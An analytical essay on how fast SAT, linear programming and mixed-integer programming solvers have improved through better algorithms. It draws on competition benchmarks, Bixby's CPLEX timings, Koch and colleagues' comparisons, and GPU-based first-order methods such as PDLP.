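Solvers gained more in the first decade on the three older sets and more in the second on the three newer ones. The formulas that remain unsolved in an old set may be exceptionally hard, like the multiplier circuit c6288. If so, the older sets understate recent progress. Laurent Simon, one of the competition's founding organisers, suspected the opposite bias, in which the way organisers now select formulas favours newer solvers. Biere and colleagues reply that newer solvers also win on the 2011 set. They do, but by a smaller margin, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

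Developers' use of old competition formulas for training also affects the results. The 2022 winner solved six more formulas than the 2021 winner on both the 2020 and the 2021 sets, which its developers could use while they worked on it, but three fewer on the 2022 set, which neither team had seen in advance. The 2022 set is therefore the best of the six for judging recent progress, and it shows gains of similar size in both decades.

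Since 2011 solvers have improved more at finding solutions than at proving that none exist. On the four sets from 2019 to 2022, the 2021 winner solved 256 more formulas with solutions than Glucose did, and 132 more formulas without solutions. This fits the methods that developers added, including local search, which can find a solution but can't prove that none exists. A hardware designer who uses SAT to prove a circuit correct has to show that the formula for a fault has no solution, and so would have noticed less progress than the totals suggest.

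Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all have an interest in good results for new solvers, as entrants or organisers of the competitions. They also cite evidence against their view. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 inside programs for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. These programs call a SAT solver many times on slightly different formulas. Except on two families of problems, the recent winners did no better than MiniSat. In a different test that also required many related calls, CaDiCaL was far ahead of MiniSat. Bruno Dutertre compared solvers on formulas about computer arithmetic and found that recent ones beat MiniSat, though the second-best solver in the competition came seventh in his comparison.

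These results rule out exhaustion on competition formulas, since solvers kept improving for more than a decade after 2010. But counts of solved formulas do not give a growth rate for A, for the same reason as with Knuth's solvers.

### Entrants, teams and shared code

The easiest measure of research effort for this period is the number of entrants, which rose from 19 to dozens, but an entry in 2022 could involve far less work than one in 2002. Biere and colleagues note that the early competitions did not require entrants to publish their code. Limmat, the 2002 winner, followed Chaff's ideas, but Chaff's source code was unavailable then, so Limmat's author had to write his own version. Today a team can download the previous winner, change one part and enter the result.

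Many winners have built on earlier solvers. Glucose is based on MiniSat, and MapleSAT on Glucose. A different group of authors modified MapleSAT for each of its later victories. In 2015 Jingchao Chen won with a solver that used Lingeling to simplify formulas and Glucose to search. The 2021 winner is a version of Kissat that learns during the search which of two rules for choosing guesses works better. Another team added random walks to it and won in 2022. The winning teams were still small, usually one to five authors.

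Shared code makes each author more productive, because nobody has to rewrite watched literals or clause deletion before testing a new idea, but it also means that twenty entries amount to fewer than twenty independent attempts. When Biere and colleagues compared the solving times of all the winners on 2,000 formulas, the winners of 2021 and 2022 had the most similar times of any pair. If many teams make small changes to the same program, doubling the number of entries may bring little extra progress, and a fit of the Jones law would give a low lambda.

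A count of entrants also leaves out the work of the organisers, who collect formulas, check answers and run the solvers. In *SAT Competition 2020*, Froleyks, Heule and colleagues describe the contests as an open international series, and the five of them worked at institutions in five countries. Developers also need much more computing than they did in the 1990s. One comparison on the scale of the SAT Museum takes about 64,000 runs of up to 83 minutes each, and Biere and colleagues used as many as 512 processor cores at once.

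### Solvers that language models improve

In 2025 researchers began to report competitive results from solvers that language models had modified. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a search for better heuristics, the rules a solver uses to make choices such as which variable to guess next. Its tests used formulas from the 2023 and 2024 competitions and others that the Picat solver had generated.

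SATLUTION changes whole programs. According to *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), it started with the source code of solvers from the 2024 competition and improved them through repeated changes and tests, using only formulas from that year. The researchers then tested three of the resulting solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas, and all three solved more of them than that year's human-written winners, at both short and long time limits. They also solved the 2024 formulas faster on average than the winners of either year, but SATLUTION had trained on those formulas.

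The result on the 2025 formulas matters more, because the human entrants also had to prepare without those formulas and so had similar information. However, the researchers ran this test themselves, outside the official competition. Their absolute results for the winning solvers differed from the official ones, although the top three finished in the same order. If they had tried many evolved solvers on the 2025 formulas and reported only the best three, the comparison would be biased towards SATLUTION. Entering a solver in a competition before the organisers release the formulas would rule this out.

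A small improvement to one year's winner can also be enough to match or beat the next year's. On the 2022 set, the winner of 2021 solved 8 more formulas than the previous year's Kissat, and the winner of 2022 solved 3 fewer than the winner of 2021. SATLUTION also began with programs that contained more than twenty years of other people's work, from clause learning to Kissat's local search.

Such systems make counts of entrants and authors even less useful for estimating returns. One small team can now have a language model propose and test many changes, much as Stockfish's developers do with Fishtest. The relevant inputs would then be the language model's computing use and the number of solver runs, and SAT competitions have never counted either.

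## Linear programming from the simplex method to 2004

SAT solvers can need exponential time on some formulas, but mathematicians have known since 1979 of a method for solving linear programs whose running time never grows exponentially. That method proved too slow in practice. The programs people used instead became thousands of times faster between 1988 and 2004, and much of that gain came from better versions of the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947.

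### Moving from corner to corner

Suppose that a factory makes x tonnes of paint and y tonnes of varnish a day, and earns 3 thousand dollars per tonne of paint and 2 thousand per tonne of varnish. Its owner wants the largest profit, 3x + 2y, under three limits:

- x ≤ 5 (capacity of the paint machine)
- x + y ≤ 7 (space in the tanks)
- x + 2y ≤ 12 (hours of labour)

Neither x nor y can be negative. On a graph, the possible plans fill a region with five corners, at (0, 0), (5, 0), (5, 2), (2, 5) and (0, 6). Because profit is linear, at least one of the best plans is at a corner.

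Dantzig's simplex method starts at a corner and moves along the edges to better corners. At (0, 0) the profit is 0. An extra tonne of paint earns more than an extra tonne of varnish, so the method raises x until it reaches the first limit, at (5, 0), where the profit is 15. Then it raises y. The labour limit would allow 3.5 tonnes of varnish, but the tanks allow only 2, so the method stops at (5, 2), where the profit is 19. The corners on either side earn 15 and 16. Because the region has no dents, if neither neighbouring corner is better, no other plan is better either.

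Adding the first limit to twice the second gives 3x + 2y ≤ 19, which also proves that 19 is the maximum. The dual simplex method, which Carlton Lemke proposed in 1954, improves such proofs instead of plans. It might start by adding twice the first limit to the third, which shows only that the profit can't exceed 22. The first and third limits are both tight at (5, 3.5), but that plan needs too much tank space. The method therefore replaces the third limit with the second, which gives the plan (5, 2) and the bound of 19. This plan breaks no limit, so the method stops.

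The dual method is useful when someone adds a limit to a problem after solving it. If the paint machine can now make only 4 tonnes, the old plan is impossible, but the dual method can start from it and reach the new optimum, (4, 3), in one step. MIP programs do this constantly, because they force variables to take whole values by adding such limits. Robert Bixby, a founder of the company that made the LP program CPLEX, writes in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) that until about 1990, LP programs rarely used the dual method except to re-solve a problem after a limit was added.

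### Crossing the interior

Interior-point methods avoid the corners until the end. The most successful kind, the barrier method, adds a term to the profit that penalises plans close to a limit:

3x + 2y + μ · [log x + log y + log(5 − x) + log(7 − x − y) + log(12 − x − 2y)]

Each logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the plan approaches the corresponding limit, so the best plan lies strictly inside the region. It is about (4.1, 2.35) when μ is 1, with a profit of 17, and about (4.9, 2.05) when μ is 0.1, with a profit of 18.8. As μ shrinks, the best plan approaches (5, 2) without visiting any other corner. A final stage, called crossover, then moves to the exact corner, which MIP programs need as a starting point for the dual method.

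An interior-point method takes few steps, but each requires a lot of computation. In 1989 Bixby and four colleagues combined it with simplex on an American Airlines crew-scheduling model with 837 constraints and almost 13 million variables. According to the log in Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, they first solved five smaller versions of the model with an interior-point program, which took 9 to 33 steps each time. They then switched to simplex, which took up to 648 steps per round. The whole computation took 247 seconds on a Cray supercomputer.

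### Sparse matrices and presolve

Every simplex step also involves solving systems of equations with as many unknowns as the model has constraints. For large models, this is feasible only because most of the coefficients are zero. The largest model listed in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* (Bixby and Rothberg, 2003) has 10.8 million constraints and 19.9 million variables, so a full table of its coefficients would have about 215 trillion entries. Only 49 million of them are nonzero, fewer than five per constraint.

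Sparse matrix techniques store only the nonzero entries of a matrix and are designed to keep the intermediate results sparse too. LP solvers factor the matrix into two triangular ones, which makes the equations easy to solve one at a time. Only one column of the matrix changes from one corner to the next, so the solver can update the factors for many steps before recalculating them. These updates were already standard in the 1970s. Around 1990, developers found much faster ways to skip the zeros in large models.

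Presolve shrinks the model before the main method starts, much as SatELite simplified SAT formulas. If the factory had a fourth limit, x + 3y ≤ 30, presolve could delete it, because the other limits keep x at or below 5 and y at or below 6, so x + 3y cannot exceed 23. Whizard, a mainframe program from about 1980, was among the first to use presolve with real success.

### Better guarantees and measured speed

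In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which Dantzig's method visits every corner of a distorted cube. With 50 variables, the cube has more than 10^15 corners. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that another approach, the ellipsoid method, never takes exponential time on a linear program. Bixby calls this a fundamental theoretical advance, but programmers who tried to use the method soon gave up.

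Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T's Bell Laboratories published an interior-point method in 1984. For a model with n variables, its guaranteed limit on the number of operations was lower than Khachiyan's by a factor that grows as n^2.5, which is about 30 million at 1,000 variables. Karmarkar's method was also practical, unlike Khachiyan's, and it led to the barrier methods in use today.

These guarantees are a poor guide to speed on real problems. In tests that Bixby and Rothberg reported in 2003, the barrier method was only 1.2 times as fast on average as the better of the two simplex methods, even though simplex has no comparable guarantee. Hard cases like those Klee and Minty built seem to be rare in practice. Finding the efficiency factor, A, for linear programming therefore requires timing the programs on real models.

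### Bixby's measurements

Bixby did this for CPLEX, which he first sold in 1988. His main account is *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (2002), and the slides by Bixby and Rothberg describe the method. Their largest single test used 680 real models, with a limit of four days per model. They ran two methods on each model, divided one running time by the other, and took the geometric mean of the 680 ratios, which keeps a few huge gains from dominating the result. If a new program is 100 times faster on one model and no faster on another, the geometric mean is 10, while the ordinary average is about 50.

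No single test could cover more than ten years, so the estimate for 1988 to 2002 combined several. It gave a speedup of 2,360 times from algorithms and 800 times from machines. Bixby's update to 2004 raised these to 3,300 and 1,600, which multiply to about 5.3 million. Over the 16 years, algorithms became 66 percent faster each year and computers 59 percent faster. *The age of optimization* (1994) likewise judged that algorithms had contributed as much as computers over the previous decade.

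Grötschel (2004), in *OR on OR*, reproduced some of the comparisons from Bixby's paper. XMP was a research program from 1979.

| Change | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| XMP to CPLEX 1.0 | 4.7 |
| CPLEX 1.0 to CPLEX 5.0 | 22 |
| CPLEX 5.0 to CPLEX 7.1 | 3.7 |
| XMP to CPLEX 7.1 | 960 |
| Sun 3/50 workstation to Pentium 4 PC | 800 |
| Intel 386 PC to Compaq server | 400 |
| IBM 3090 mainframe to Compaq server | 45 |
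| Cray X-MP supercomputer to Compaq server | 10 |

The hardware factor depends heavily on the starting machine. For a company that already owned a Cray in the late 1980s, faster machines brought a tenfold gain at most, and nearly all later progress came from software. The factor of 800 applies to someone who replaced a small workstation with a PC.

The software factors for the three steps from XMP to CPLEX 7.1 multiply to 383, but the table gives 960 for the whole change. The tests may have used different models or different simplex methods. Gains also depend on model size. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, cite an average gain of 2.3 on 677 models between 1997 and 2001, but more than 20 on models with over 500,000 constraints.

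The figure of 2,360 also compares the primal (original) simplex method in 1988 with whichever of three methods was fastest on each model later. Bixby acknowledges that this choice is open to dispute. A user would have to guess the fastest method in advance or run all three at once. By Bixby and Rothberg's figures, the best of the three was 7.5 times as fast as the current primal simplex method. That leaves a factor of about 315 for better programming of primal simplex itself, which therefore contributed far more than the availability of the other two methods.

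It is less clear which program was the baseline. In the table, the factor from CPLEX 1.0 to 7.1 is 81, or about 610 if the later user can choose among three methods. Even the larger factor is only a quarter of 2,360. The factor from XMP is about 2,900, which is much closer, so "primal simplex in 1988" may refer to XMP. However, Bixby's 2012 article describes the gains as improvements in CPLEX.

Neither CPLEX 1.0 nor XMP was necessarily the best program available. In a 1986 comparison on small models, LINDO on a PC took 166 times as long as IBM's MPSX/370 on a mainframe. Bixby estimates that the mainframe was about 15 times as fast as the PC, so IBM's software was about 11 times as efficient as LINDO. If CPLEX 1.0 or XMP was similarly far behind the mainframe programs, part of the measured gain came from catching up with them. Comparing CPLEX 7.1 with Whizard or MPSX/370 on one machine would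 have been a fairer test of the whole field's progress, but the older programs were mostly written in assembler for old mainframes.

### The 82-year model

The most famous figures for linear programming come from a single production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby and Rothberg timed several versions of CPLEX on it, all on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 PC:

| Program | Time |
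|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours |
| CPLEX 8.0 (2002) | 86.7 seconds |
| Version of February 2003 | 59.1 seconds |

The run with CPLEX 1.0 started in Houston on 13 November 2002 and lasted until mid-December. The total gain from software is 43,500-fold. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, adds that the run used Dantzig's primal simplex algorithm. If the later runs also used it, interior-point methods contributed nothing to the software gain.

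The figure of 82 years is a calculation that nobody checked by measurement. It comes from multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, a round number for the improvement in hardware since 1988, which gives 81.6 years. The well-known factor of 43 million comes from multiplying 43,500 by the same 1,000. Replacing the 1,000 with 10, Bixby's estimate for a Cray, reduces the 82 years to less than one. An ordinary user in 1988 could not have started the computation, because a list with one eight-byte number per variable takes almost 13 megabytes and the Sun 3/50 came with 4 megabytes of memory.

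Martin Grötschel, a mathematician at the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB), made the example famous using Bixby's measurements. In his 2004 talk, he credited Bixby for the average speedups. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology used the model in *Designing a Digital Future*, a report on publicly funded computing research. The passage, quoted in Cook's *Algorithms vs Moore's Law* (2015), attributes the figures to Grötschel and introduces them as "just one example".

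Later versions often omitted this qualification. A commenter in the forum thread *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* complained that people quote the report without its context, and brianpeiris (2016) posted the passage under the title *Algorithms Rule Performance*. The average figures have also been misreported. Gurobi's *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future (Part 2)* claims that LP algorithms became five million times faster between 1988 and 2004, but that number includes the 1,600-fold gain from hardware. Grace's 2013 survey also brought the example into AI forecasting.

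The Pentium 4 timings are good evidence that software alone can make a large model tens of thousands of times faster to solve. Like Marques-Silva's hand-picked SAT formulas, they don't show how common such gains are. Bixby and Rothberg had seen the results for many models before they presented this one, and its gain was 18 times their average for almost the same period.

ZIB's slides *Real Time Applications* (2009) describe a planning system for beef production that had to solve a model with 241,321 constraints repeatedly, after small changes to the orders. CPLEX 1.0 took 4.4 seconds and CPLEX 9.0 took 0.7. The newer version was only about six times faster because the program could start from an earlier solution, which left even the old version little to do. For the company that used this model, sixteen years of better algorithms mattered much less than faster computers, which the slides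 credit with a factor of 20 since 1997 alone.

### What happened after Karmarkar

In the mid-1980s many people thought that LP software had improved about as far as it could. Early progress had been fast. In 1953 Dantzig and William Orchard-Hays, at the RAND Corporation, needed 8 hours to solve a problem with 26 constraints, partly because someone had to feed cards into the machine by hand. By the early 1970s mainframe programs could handle 32,000 constraints. After that, according to Bixby, the basic simplex methods changed little for over a decade. His 2022 slides describe funding for optimisation in the 1970s as widely available, so money was not the obstacle, at least at first. Much of the funding went into planning applications that took three or four years to build and often disappointed their owners.

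Large gains were still possible, although progress appeared to have run out. Programmers had hardly tried solving whole problems with the dual method of 1954, and the 315-fold gain in primal simplex came later.

Karmarkar's 1984 paper attracted researchers. Bixby describes "a remarkable flurry of theoretical work" and a revival of interest in both kinds of method. AT&T developed KORBX, a commercial system based on Karmarkar's method, but it sold poorly. Irvin Lustig, Roy Marsten and David Shanno wrote OB1, the leading barrier program of about 1991. IBM replaced MPSX/370 with a new program, OSL, written mainly by John Forrest and John Tomlin.

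Bixby tried to get funding for work on LP computation in 1987 and 1988, three to four years after Karmarkar's paper, and reports "zero success". He founded CPLEX Optimization with Janet Lowe instead. Computer makers then became important partners because they wanted to sell machines. United Airlines told Cray Research that it would buy computers if somebody could solve LAU2, a model for assigning aircraft to flights. Silicon Graphics worked with CPLEX on a new barrier program.

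The LAU2 model shows how simplex improved in response to its new rival. It had only 4,420 constraints, but in the late 1980s CPLEX 1.0 ran on it for seven hours on a Cray without finding a feasible plan. John Gregory of Cray solved it with OB1 in 1,200 seconds and advised Bixby to give up on simplex. Bixby instead tried the dual method with a better rule for choosing the next edge, called the steepest-edge rule. It compares the gain per unit of distance along each edge, so a change of units can't make an edge look better than it is. On one workstation, CPLEX 3.0 later took 27,765 seconds to solve LAU2 with primal simplex, 1,400 with the barrier method, 2,440 with the dual method and its usual rule, and 273 with the dual method and the steepest-edge rule.

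The gain extended to other models. In a later test on 1,892 mixed-integer models, CPLEX 3.0 was almost 5.5 times as fast as the previous version. Bixby attributes this to the dual simplex method, which had matured by 1994. By the estimates in Grötschel's slides, CPLEX improved by about 41 percent a year between 1988 and 1997 and at least as fast over the next three or four years. These long averages hide what looks like a burst in 1994.

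Company projects also mixed algorithms with hardware. The barrier program from Silicon Graphics and CPLEX was about 40 times as fast as OSL. It needed 5 minutes instead of 3 to 4 hours for a model that American Airlines used to study a merger with US Air. A factor of 3 to 4 came from new hardware and another factor of 4 to 5 from using eight processors. The remaining factor of 3 to 4 came from a better order of calculation, and only this factor counts towards A.

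Whether more effort could explain the acceleration after 1984 depends on lambda. Suppose that LP programs had been improving by 10 percent a year before then and by Bixby's 66 percent afterwards. Ignoring beta, effort would have had to rise about fivefold with a lambda of 1, and about 70-fold with Stockfish's 0.39. A fivefold rise is plausible, because Bixby's history names only a few main developers for each of the older programs, but a 70-fold rise is not. There seems to be no yearly count of LP developers or record of company budgets to test either figure against, so even this sharp change does not give us a usable estimate of lambda.

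Karmarkar's paper is also not the kind of outside influence that economists look for, because it brought a new method as well as new researchers. Progress in simplex comes closer, since Karmarkar's mathematics could not simply be copied into a simplex program. But other things changed at the same time. Cheap PCs created new customers, airlines shared large models, and numerical analysts had published faster methods for sparse equations.

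The rapid gains seem to have ended shortly before 2004. Bixby's speedup factor for algorithms rose only from 2,360 to 3,300 in its last update. That is 18 percent a year if the earlier figure describes 2002, as in Bixby and Rothberg's slides, or 9 percent if it describes 2000, as in Grötschel's. According to Bixby, LP algorithms then made no significant progress until about 2015. Some of the effort had probably moved to mixed-integer programming, since in 1998 CPLEX's developers had begun a systematic programme to improve it.

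## Linear and integer programming solvers since 2001

After 2004, progress in linear programming (LP) solvers slowed while mixed-integer programming (MIP) solvers kept improving, even though many of the same companies work on both. Koch and colleagues compared the best commercial solvers of about 2001 with those of 2020 and found that better software had made LPs about 9 times as fast to solve and MIPs about 50 times as fast. Better hardware contributed another factor of about 20.

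For LP, a ninefold gain over 20 years means the efficiency factor, A, grew by 12 percent a year and doubled every 6.3 years. For MIP, A grew by 22 percent a year and doubled every 3.5 years. Bixby measured an improvement of 66 percent a year in LP software between 1988 and 2004, so LP progress slowed sharply.

### How Koch and colleagues compared the programs

For each problem, Koch and colleagues took the fastest time any program of the period achieved, which they call the "virtual best". The old programs were CPLEX, Xpress and, for LPs only, MOSEK, in versions from 2000 to 2003. The new ones were later versions of these three, plus Gurobi and, for LPs only, COPT. Koch and colleagues used the virtual best for both periods, whereas Bixby compared one method in 1988 with the best of three at a later date.

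All the programs ran with default settings on an eight-core desktop computer. The test problems were 60 LPs and 339 MIPs, mostly from public collections, excluding those too easy to time. The average gains are based on the 56 LPs and 105 MIPs that both groups solved within 24 hours. Koch and colleagues used shifted geometric means, which add a small constant to every value before averaging and subtract it afterwards, so that very small values don't distort the average.

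Koch and colleagues measured the effect of hardware by running the 2000 version of CPLEX on a borrowed Pentium III and on a new computer. It solved 33 LPs an average of 21 times faster on the new computer. A second test used CPLEX's code for network flow problems, which apparently had not changed between 2000 and 2019. In slides on the study, they give an average time of 1,146 seconds on the Pentium III and 56 seconds on the new computer. With its other cores busy, the new computer needed 121 seconds, which would lower the speedup from hardware to about 9 times.

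The factors of 9 and 50 are speedups in elapsed time, not reductions in computation. Koch and colleagues ran the new programs with one thread and with eight, and kept the faster result. The old programs used a single thread, except when Xpress or MOSEK solved an LP with the barrier method. A program that finishes in half the time by using eight cores hasn't become more efficient in the sense of A. But the hardware factor comes from single-threaded tests, so any gain from extra cores counts as algorithmic progress. Both factors are therefore probably too high as values of A, though it is unclear by how much. Koch and colleagues also acknowledge that developers had tuned the new programs on some of the test problems.

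### Problems that the old programs could not finish

Given a day on the modern computer, the old programs failed to solve 149 of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, a standard MIP test set. The new programs took an average of 104 seconds on these 149 problems and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes.

An analyst could include such problems in the average by pretending that each unfinished run ended at the time limit, or at some multiple of it as a penalty. Koch and colleagues calculated what this would do to the speedup on MIPLIB 2017:

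| An unfinished run counts as | Limit of 1 hour | Limit of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The same programs and problems can thus produce almost any speedup, so Koch and colleagues reported the factor of 50 and the unsolved problems separately. Running the old programs for 24 hours instead of 2 solved only 14 more problems, so a computer twelve times as fast would hardly have helped either.

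The old LP programs, by contrast, eventually solved every LP in the test that the new ones could, given enough memory. The factor of 9 therefore covers nearly the whole LP set, but the factor of 50 covers less than a third of the MIP set, so the real difference between LP and MIP is larger than these averages suggest.

Progress on very large LPs was also faster than average. When an LP with 29 million variables was published in 2008, no program could solve it. CPLEX solved it in 2009 after 139 days, and modern programs needed 16.5 hours on a server with 88 cores. This roughly 200-fold speedup is partly due to better hardware.

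### Why integer programming gained more

A MIP program solves many LPs. For example, the paint factory from the previous section, with a profit of 3x + 2y, might have to make whole tonnes and have tank space for only 6.5. Without the whole-number rule, the best plan is (5, 1.5), with a profit of 18. Since y must be a whole number, branch and bound splits the problem into one branch where y is at most 1 and another where y is at least 2. The first branch gives (5, 1), which meets the whole-number rule and has a profit of 17. The second gives (4.5, 2), with a profit of 17.5, so the program splits it again. If x is at most 4, the best profit is 17, no better than the plan already found. If x is at least 5, no plan fits in the tanks. The program has now solved five LPs and proved that 17 is the maximum.

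A cutting plane would have made this search unnecessary. x and y must be whole numbers, so their sum must be too, and the tank limit x + y ≤ 6.5 can be tightened to x + y ≤ 6. This excludes no whole-number plan, and the first LP then gives (5, 1). Presolve could also have tightened the limit. Solvers also use heuristics to look for good whole-number plans early, for example by rounding (5, 1.5) down to (5, 1), which lets them discard more branches.

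Avoiding a branch also avoids everything below it, so these methods can save far more time than a faster LP method could. Of the 339 MIPs, the old programs solved 2 without branching and the new ones solved 25. On the problem neos-1171737, the old programs examined 28,354 branches in over 32 hours on the Pentium III. The new ones needed no branching and took 2.7 seconds on the modern computer, which is almost 44,000 times faster. Hardware accounts for only a factor of about 20.

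MIP developers also had more unused ideas to draw on. According to Bixby, commercial MIP programs of the late 1990s still relied largely on methods from the 1970s, although mathematicians had since published important work on cutting planes and presolve. CPLEX's developers added as many of these ideas as they could to version 6.5 in 1998, which made it more than ten times as fast as the previous version. This sudden gain drew on some thirty years of academic research.

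Later gains are hard to assign to particular methods. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes them to decades of small improvements. Koch and colleagues add that the methods help one another, since one simplification often makes another possible. They also report that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than earlier ideas did, though every release still brought significant gains.

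### Gains from one version to the next

Older studies of MIP progress, most of which Koch and colleagues summarise, compared releases of a single program:

| Releases | Average speedup | Speedup on hard models |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) to 8.0 (2002) | 12 | 528 |
| CPLEX 8.0 (2002) to 12.5 (2012) | 4.7 | up to 79 |
| CPLEX 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007), direct comparison | 68 | not given |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0, Bixby's chain of releases | 29,000 | not given |
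| Gurobi 1.0 (2009) to 5.0 (2012), Gurobi's own figure | 16 | not given |

The third and fourth rows describe the same two releases, with the same time limit and nearly the same number of models. Andrea Lodi's direct comparison understates the gain because CPLEX 1.2 finished only 15 percent of the models, and each unfinished run probably counted as 30,000 seconds. Bixby instead compared each release with the next, left out the models that neither could solve, and multiplied the average gains.

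This chain can produce a larger gain than the gain measured on any single model. Suppose three releases are tested on two models with a time limit of 10,000 seconds. The second release cuts the first model's time from 10,000 seconds to 100, and the third release does the same for the second model. The first step counts only the first model, with a gain of 100. The second step counts both models, with gains of 1 and 100, whose geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the two steps gives a gain of 1,000, although neither model has a measured gain above 100.

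A 68-fold gain over 16 years is 30 percent a year, and a 29,000-fold gain is 90 percent. MIP progress slowed either sharply or only a little after 2007, depending on which figure one uses. The first two rows of the table, both direct comparisons, suggest that CPLEX's rate of improvement fell earlier, from 64 percent a year before 2002 to 17 percent afterwards.

Writers outside the field usually quote Bixby's MIP chain. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup from 1991 to 2015, apparently from the same chain with later Gurobi releases added. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites 21 years of CPLEX and Gurobi releases as evidence of steady progress in linear programming, but the period and programs match those of the MIP chain. The 2020 paper cautions that the head of Gurobi designed the benchmark and had a reason to show large gains.

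Gurobi's own figures also point to a slowdown. From version 1.0 to 5.0, its speed on MIPs doubled on average with each whole-number release. Gurobi reports that version 10.0 was 13 percent faster than 9.5 on MIPs, and 24 percent faster on models that took over 100 seconds. For version 13.0, it claims a gain of about 16 percent on such models. Gurobi's *What's New* reports larger gains for version 14.0 over 13.0, of 26 percent for MIPs, 24 percent for the dual simplex method and 22 percent for the barrier method. Outsiders can't check these results because the tests use the company's private models.

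The open-source program SCIP improved unevenly. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2021) reports that version 8.0 was 17 percent faster than 7.0 on MIPs, and 52 percent faster on hard ones. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) reports that version 9.0 was only 1 percent faster than 8.0 overall and 6 percent faster on hard models, though it solved 19 more of the 785 test problems. Fixing bugs had slowed it down, so if speed is the only measure of progress, that work had a negative return.

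### A method that needs only multiplication

Since 2021 LP developers have adopted first-order methods, which Bixby's tests did not include. These methods use only gradients, which show how a small change in a plan would affect its value. One of them, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), became known through a 2011 paper on image processing by Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock. In 2021 David Applegate and colleagues presented PDLP, which adapts PDHG to linear programming.

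PDHG keeps a plan and a price for each limit. For the original factory, where tank space is 7, each step works as follows:

1. For each product, subtract the cost of the capacity it uses, at current prices, from its profit.
2. Change the plan in proportion to the result, but never let an output fall below zero.
3. Calculate how far the new plan exceeds or falls short of each limit, counting the latest change in the plan twice.
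4. Raise the price of every limit that the plan exceeds and lower the others, but never below zero.

The method starts with no production, zero prices and a step size of 0.25. The first step gives the plan (0.75, 0.5), which breaks no limit, so prices stay at zero. The sixth step gives about (4.5, 3), which needs too much tank space, so the price of tank space rises to about 0.5. The prices eventually settle at 1 for the paint machine, 2 for tank space and 0 for labour. At these prices, each unit of paint uses capacity worth 3 and each unit of varnish uses capacity worth 2. These amounts equal the products' profits, so further steps leave the plan at (5, 2). The previous section used the same prices as multipliers to prove that the maximum profit is 19.

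The plan circles around the exact answer, (5, 2), as it approaches, and at this step size each additional correct digit takes about 190 steps. The simplex method solved the whole problem in two steps. A larger step size helps, but convergence is guaranteed only below a limit that depends on the coefficients, here about 0.37. PDLP speeds up PDHG by rescaling the model, adjusting the step sizes and restarting from an average of recent plans, which lies nearer the centre of the circle.

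Each step takes little computation because it needs only two matrix-vector multiplications, one to calculate the cost of each product and one to calculate the use of each limit. For a model with 49 million nonzero coefficients, each matrix-vector multiplication takes about 49 million ordinary multiplications. The simplex and barrier methods have to factor matrices, which can create many new nonzero entries, and some of the calculations can't start until others finish. In a matrix-vector multiplication, a computer can calculate each row separately, so a graphics processor (GPU) can work on thousands of rows at once. As far as Koch and colleagues knew, no leading LP or MIP program used GPUs in 2020.

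The first version of PDLP was not fully suited to GPUs because its restart rule relied on a sequential calculation. Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang replaced this rule in cuPDLP. The two methods differ only in when they restart and when they stop, according to *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026). Later programs include HPR-LP, which uses a related method, and *cuPDLPx* (2025). In October 2026, Lu and Tang's *H-PDLP* added a way to prove that an LP has no feasible plan or no finite maximum. They also published 334 such LPs as a test set.

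The main weakness of first-order methods is low accuracy. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) says that researchers traditionally considered them unsuitable for general LP solving for this reason, but reports strong results for PDLP, a solver based on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG). Gurobi recommends its own version of PDHG for extremely large LPs when an approximate solution is enough. MIP solvers usually can't use an approximate solution because they need an exact corner of the feasible region.

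### Results on graphics processors

Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has published independent tests of optimisation programs since the late 1990s. One of them uses 65 LPs, of which 16 are secret so that developers can't tune their programs to them. The programs need to find a feasible, nearly optimal plan, but not an exact corner. Mittelmann (2025), in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, gives these results:

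| Program | Processor | Average time | Solved, of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | Intel desktop processor | 25.3 seconds | 65 |
| PDLP | Intel desktop processor | 421 seconds | 50 |
| cuPDLP-C | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 47.1 seconds | 56 |
| cuPDLPx | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 41.1 seconds | 61 |
| cuOpt | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 22.4 seconds | 62 |
| COPT, GPU version | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 21.2 seconds | 64 |

On the desktop processor, PDLP took 17 times as long as COPT. Because the new method is so much slower than the older ones on the same hardware, it is not a burst in A for typical LPs. Even on an H100, a data-centre processor, the best program was only 1.2 times as fast as COPT on the desktop.

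Most of the improvement since PDLP came from hardware. Moving from PDLP on the desktop to cuPDLP-C on a GPU, with almost the same method, cut the average time ninefold. On the same GPU, cuPDLPx was only 1.15 times as fast as cuPDLP-C. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about 94 percent of the tenfold gain. However, GPU runs stopped after 1,000 seconds and the others after 15,000, which favours the GPU programs if each unfinished run counts at its time limit. Counting unfinished GPU runs as 15,000 seconds would lower hardware's share to a little over 80 percent and make cuOpt slightly slower than COPT on the desktop.

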